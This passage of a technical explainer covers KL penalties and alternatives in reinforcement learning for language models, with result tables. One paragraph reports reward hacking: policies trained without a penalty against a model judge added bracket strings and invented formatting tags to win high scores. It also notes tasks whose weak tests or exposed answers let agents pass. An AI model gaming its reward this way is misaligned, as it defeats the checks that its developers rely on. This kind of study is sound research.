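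The proof of this link assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, but language models choose discrete tokens. The proof also covers only sharp errors. A reward model that overrates all long answers could have a broad, flat peak in the wrong place, and gradient regularisation might even favour that peak.

To apply the method, the code calculates the gradient, moves the weights a tiny distance along it, and calculates the gradient again on the same responses. The difference shows how the gradient's size is changing. In the mathematics experiments, this raised the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly matters next to the 7.4 seconds spent generating responses.

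The main preference experiment used general instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset. GPT-4.1 Nano labelled the pairs for the reward model and judged the final answers against reference responses.

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, no restraint | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
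| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularisation did best at every model size, though by less than two points for the smaller models. The researchers repeated the whole process, including supervised training and the reward model, twice more for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty all three times, by 1.6 to 3.2 points. Resets did best in the run with the most accurate reward model.

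Resets clearly outperformed a fixed reference on Reddit summaries, but most of that advantage disappeared here. A fixed KL penalty still beat no restraint at every size, so these results support replacing the penalty with something better more than removing it.

### A reference that follows behind

A moving average changes the reference a little at every step. After each update, Zhang and Ba set the reference's weights to

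θ_ref ← η θ_ref + (1 − η) θ

where θ stands for the policy's weights and η is slightly below 1. At η = 0.99, the reference moves 1% of the way towards the policy each time.

Their analysis treats the reward gradient as constant and approximates KL by a quadratic function of the change in weights. Let c be the learning rate times β times the curvature of KL in the direction of movement. The policy and its reference settle into a steady motion, and their equations imply that the policy moves at

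(1 − η) / (1 − η + c)

of the speed it would have without a penalty. At η = 0.99 and c = 0.01, that is half speed, with the reference about 100 steps behind. For a fixed reference η is 1, the fraction is zero, and the policy comes to a stop. A moving-average reference therefore limits speed, while a fixed one limits distance. The motion is stable only if c stays below 1 + η for the direction with the greatest curvature. Above that, each correction overshoots by more than the last.

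The moving average and the top-k KL estimate together raised a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model's score on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, from 50.8% with GRPO to 53.9%. The search experiments described earlier suggest that the moving reference also helps by itself. All of these tasks had checkable answers.

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, keep the starting model in the penalty and add the current policy, π_t:

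β × [w KL(π ‖ π_ref) + (1 − w) KL(π ‖ π_t)]

The weight w is between 0 and 1. Adding the logarithms inside the two terms gives, up to a constant, β times the KL divergence from a single reference proportional to π_ref^w × π_t^(1−w), a geometric mixture of the two models.

The mixture changes with the current policy but always includes the starting model. In an ideal first round, the current policy is still the starting model, so the result is the ordinary tilted policy. Each later round keeps a fraction 1 − w of the accumulated log-ratio and adds r/β, apart from a constant for each prompt. Over many rounds, the log-ratio approaches r/(wβ), as in a single run at strength wβ. For rounds that all use β = 1, the table shows which β would give the same policy in one run from the starting model.

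| Ideal rounds | Fixed reference | Resets | Mixture, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| No limit | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

In the running example, the policy would give response C almost every time after ten resets at β = 1. The mixture would stop at the β = 0.5 policy, which gives C about half the time.

He and colleagues tested the double penalty with PPO and a learned reward on Anthropic's helpfulness data. A 72-billion-parameter language model judged the answers. Ordinary PPO beat the starting model in 80.9% of comparisons, and PPO with the double penalty beat it in 88.4%. The double penalty also earned more reward at a given KL from the starting model. No policy can beat the tilted policies on that trade-off, so the improvement must come from training that gets closer to them.

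### Recipes without a penalty

Several open recipes have now removed the KL penalty from reinforcement learning. According to Ackermann and colleagues, GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 removed it while Kimi K2 kept it, though Huang and colleagues describe the Kimi method as implicitly resetting its reference to a recent policy.

In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) set β to zero when they trained models to complete tasks in a computer terminal. Their 9-billion-parameter model improved from 20.5% to 29.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but training was often unstable, with many runs collapsing after 300 steps. To stabilise it, they used higher numerical precision in the model's final layer, sampled more responses per prompt, and made the test environments more reliable, rather than adding a KL penalty. *Terminal-RSI* (2026), another recipe for terminal agents, uses PPO, also without a KL penalty.

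A reliable automatic check removes much of the reason for keeping the policy close to the reference. A learned reward model becomes less reliable as responses move away from its training data, but a correct sum is still correct however unusual the working. The policy may also need to change a lot, and in long responses most of the KL can come from wording that doesn't affect correctness. If the starting model solves a problem 1% of the time, the nearest policy that always solves it is only 4.6 nats away, a penalty of 0.18 points at β = 0.04. At the same β, drift of 0.01 nats per token over 20,000 tokens adds up to 200 nats, a penalty of 8 points, while the reward for a correct answer is 1.

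*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* warns that an objective with β = 0 no longer refers to the starting model, so training may cause forgetting. In practice, the models that Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues trained without the penalty forgot little, apparently because the training used samples from the policy itself.

The best evidence on when the penalty matters comes from an experiment in which Ackermann and colleagues changed only the source of the reward. They trained two small models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one version a program checked the final answer, and in the other a 1.5-billion-parameter language model scored it, given the correct answer. The table shows accuracy on the test problems.

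| Training | 0.5B, program | 0.5B, model judge | 1.5B, program | 1.5B, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No restraint | 52.1% | 20.7% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 24.2% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 41.0% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

When a program was the judge, the KL penalty slowed the smaller model's learning and made almost no difference to the larger one. The larger model lost nearly all its ability when it was trained without the penalty and a model was the judge. Policies trained without the penalty added strings of brackets and invented formatting tags, which the judge model scored highly. The researchers didn't tune β for this experiment, so a better value might have slowed the smaller model less.

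A reward learned from preferences is less reliable than that judge, because most preference tasks have no correct answer to check against. The success of unpenalised training on mathematics is therefore only weak evidence that preference training needs no restraint. Olmo 3 drops the penalty only when training on checked answers. Its preference stage uses DPO, which keeps a reference model in the loss.

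Automatic checks have errors too. Ivison and colleagues had a language model review 14,601 of their generated tasks. It judged that 76.4% had tests too weak to show that the work was done, and that another 10.9% left the answer where the agent could find it. Training on the repaired tasks gave a score of 65.6% on an easier terminal benchmark, up from 59.8% before the repairs. For these tasks, fixing the reward was an alternative to restraining the policy with a KL penalty.

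### Staying close to the policy that wrote the samples

Recipes that drop the reference usually still limit how far the policy moves from the one that generated the training samples. PPO does this by clipping the ratio of a token's new probability to its probability when it was sampled, so that the objective stops rewarding further change once the ratio leaves a narrow range, commonly 0.8 to 1.2.

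Ivison and colleagues used DPPO, a 2026 variant of GRPO that limits the difference between a token's old and new probabilities instead of their ratio. They set the threshold at 0.1. A token that goes from 0.1% to 0.2% has doubled in probability, which is far outside PPO's range, but DPPO allows the change because the difference is only 0.001. A token that falls from 95% to 80% stays inside PPO's range, but its difference of 0.15 exceeds the threshold, so DPPO masks it, leaving it out of the update. In early trials, they found DPPO more stable than GRPO.

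Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, builds the whole objective around the sampling policy, μ. The method, KLPO, penalises KL(π ‖ μ) using the probabilities recorded during sampling, so it needs no separate reference model. The policy being trained, π, can differ from μ for two reasons. Agents can take minutes to finish a task, so the policy has changed by the time their responses reach the trainer. Even with identical weights, the software that generates text and the software that trains the model can assign slightly different probabilities.

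The optimum is again a tilted policy, this time starting from μ, so it satisfies

β log[π(y)/μ(y)] = r(y) − c

where c is β times the logarithm of the partition function. KLPO adjusts the policy to make the squared difference between the two sides as small as possible. It replaces the unknown c with the average reward under μ plus β KL(μ ‖ π), which equals c at the optimum. In the running example, with the reference as μ and β = 1, these are 0.350 and 0.209, and they add up to the 0.559 found earlier.

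KLPO uses logarithms, which avoids the extreme weights that old samples otherwise need. The 1,000-token response in the earlier example had a weight of about 21,000, but its log-ratio in KLPO is 10. Zhang also derives a version for single tokens that learns from one response per prompt, whereas GRPO needs a group of responses.

None of these methods limits how far the policy ends up from where it started. Suppose a policy is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and every update shifts its mean by 0.1. The KL between consecutive policies is 0.005 nats. After 500 steps in the same direction, the mean has moved by 50 and the KL from the start is 1,250 nats. If each step's direction were random, the expected KL from the start would be only 2.5 nats, though both runs would satisfy the same limit on each step.

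Small updates keep the training samples relevant to the policy that learns from them, but they don't keep the policy near the responses that people compared unless developers also collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model along the way. A limit on total distance from the reference would still allow the policy to move that whole distance in one badly estimated update.
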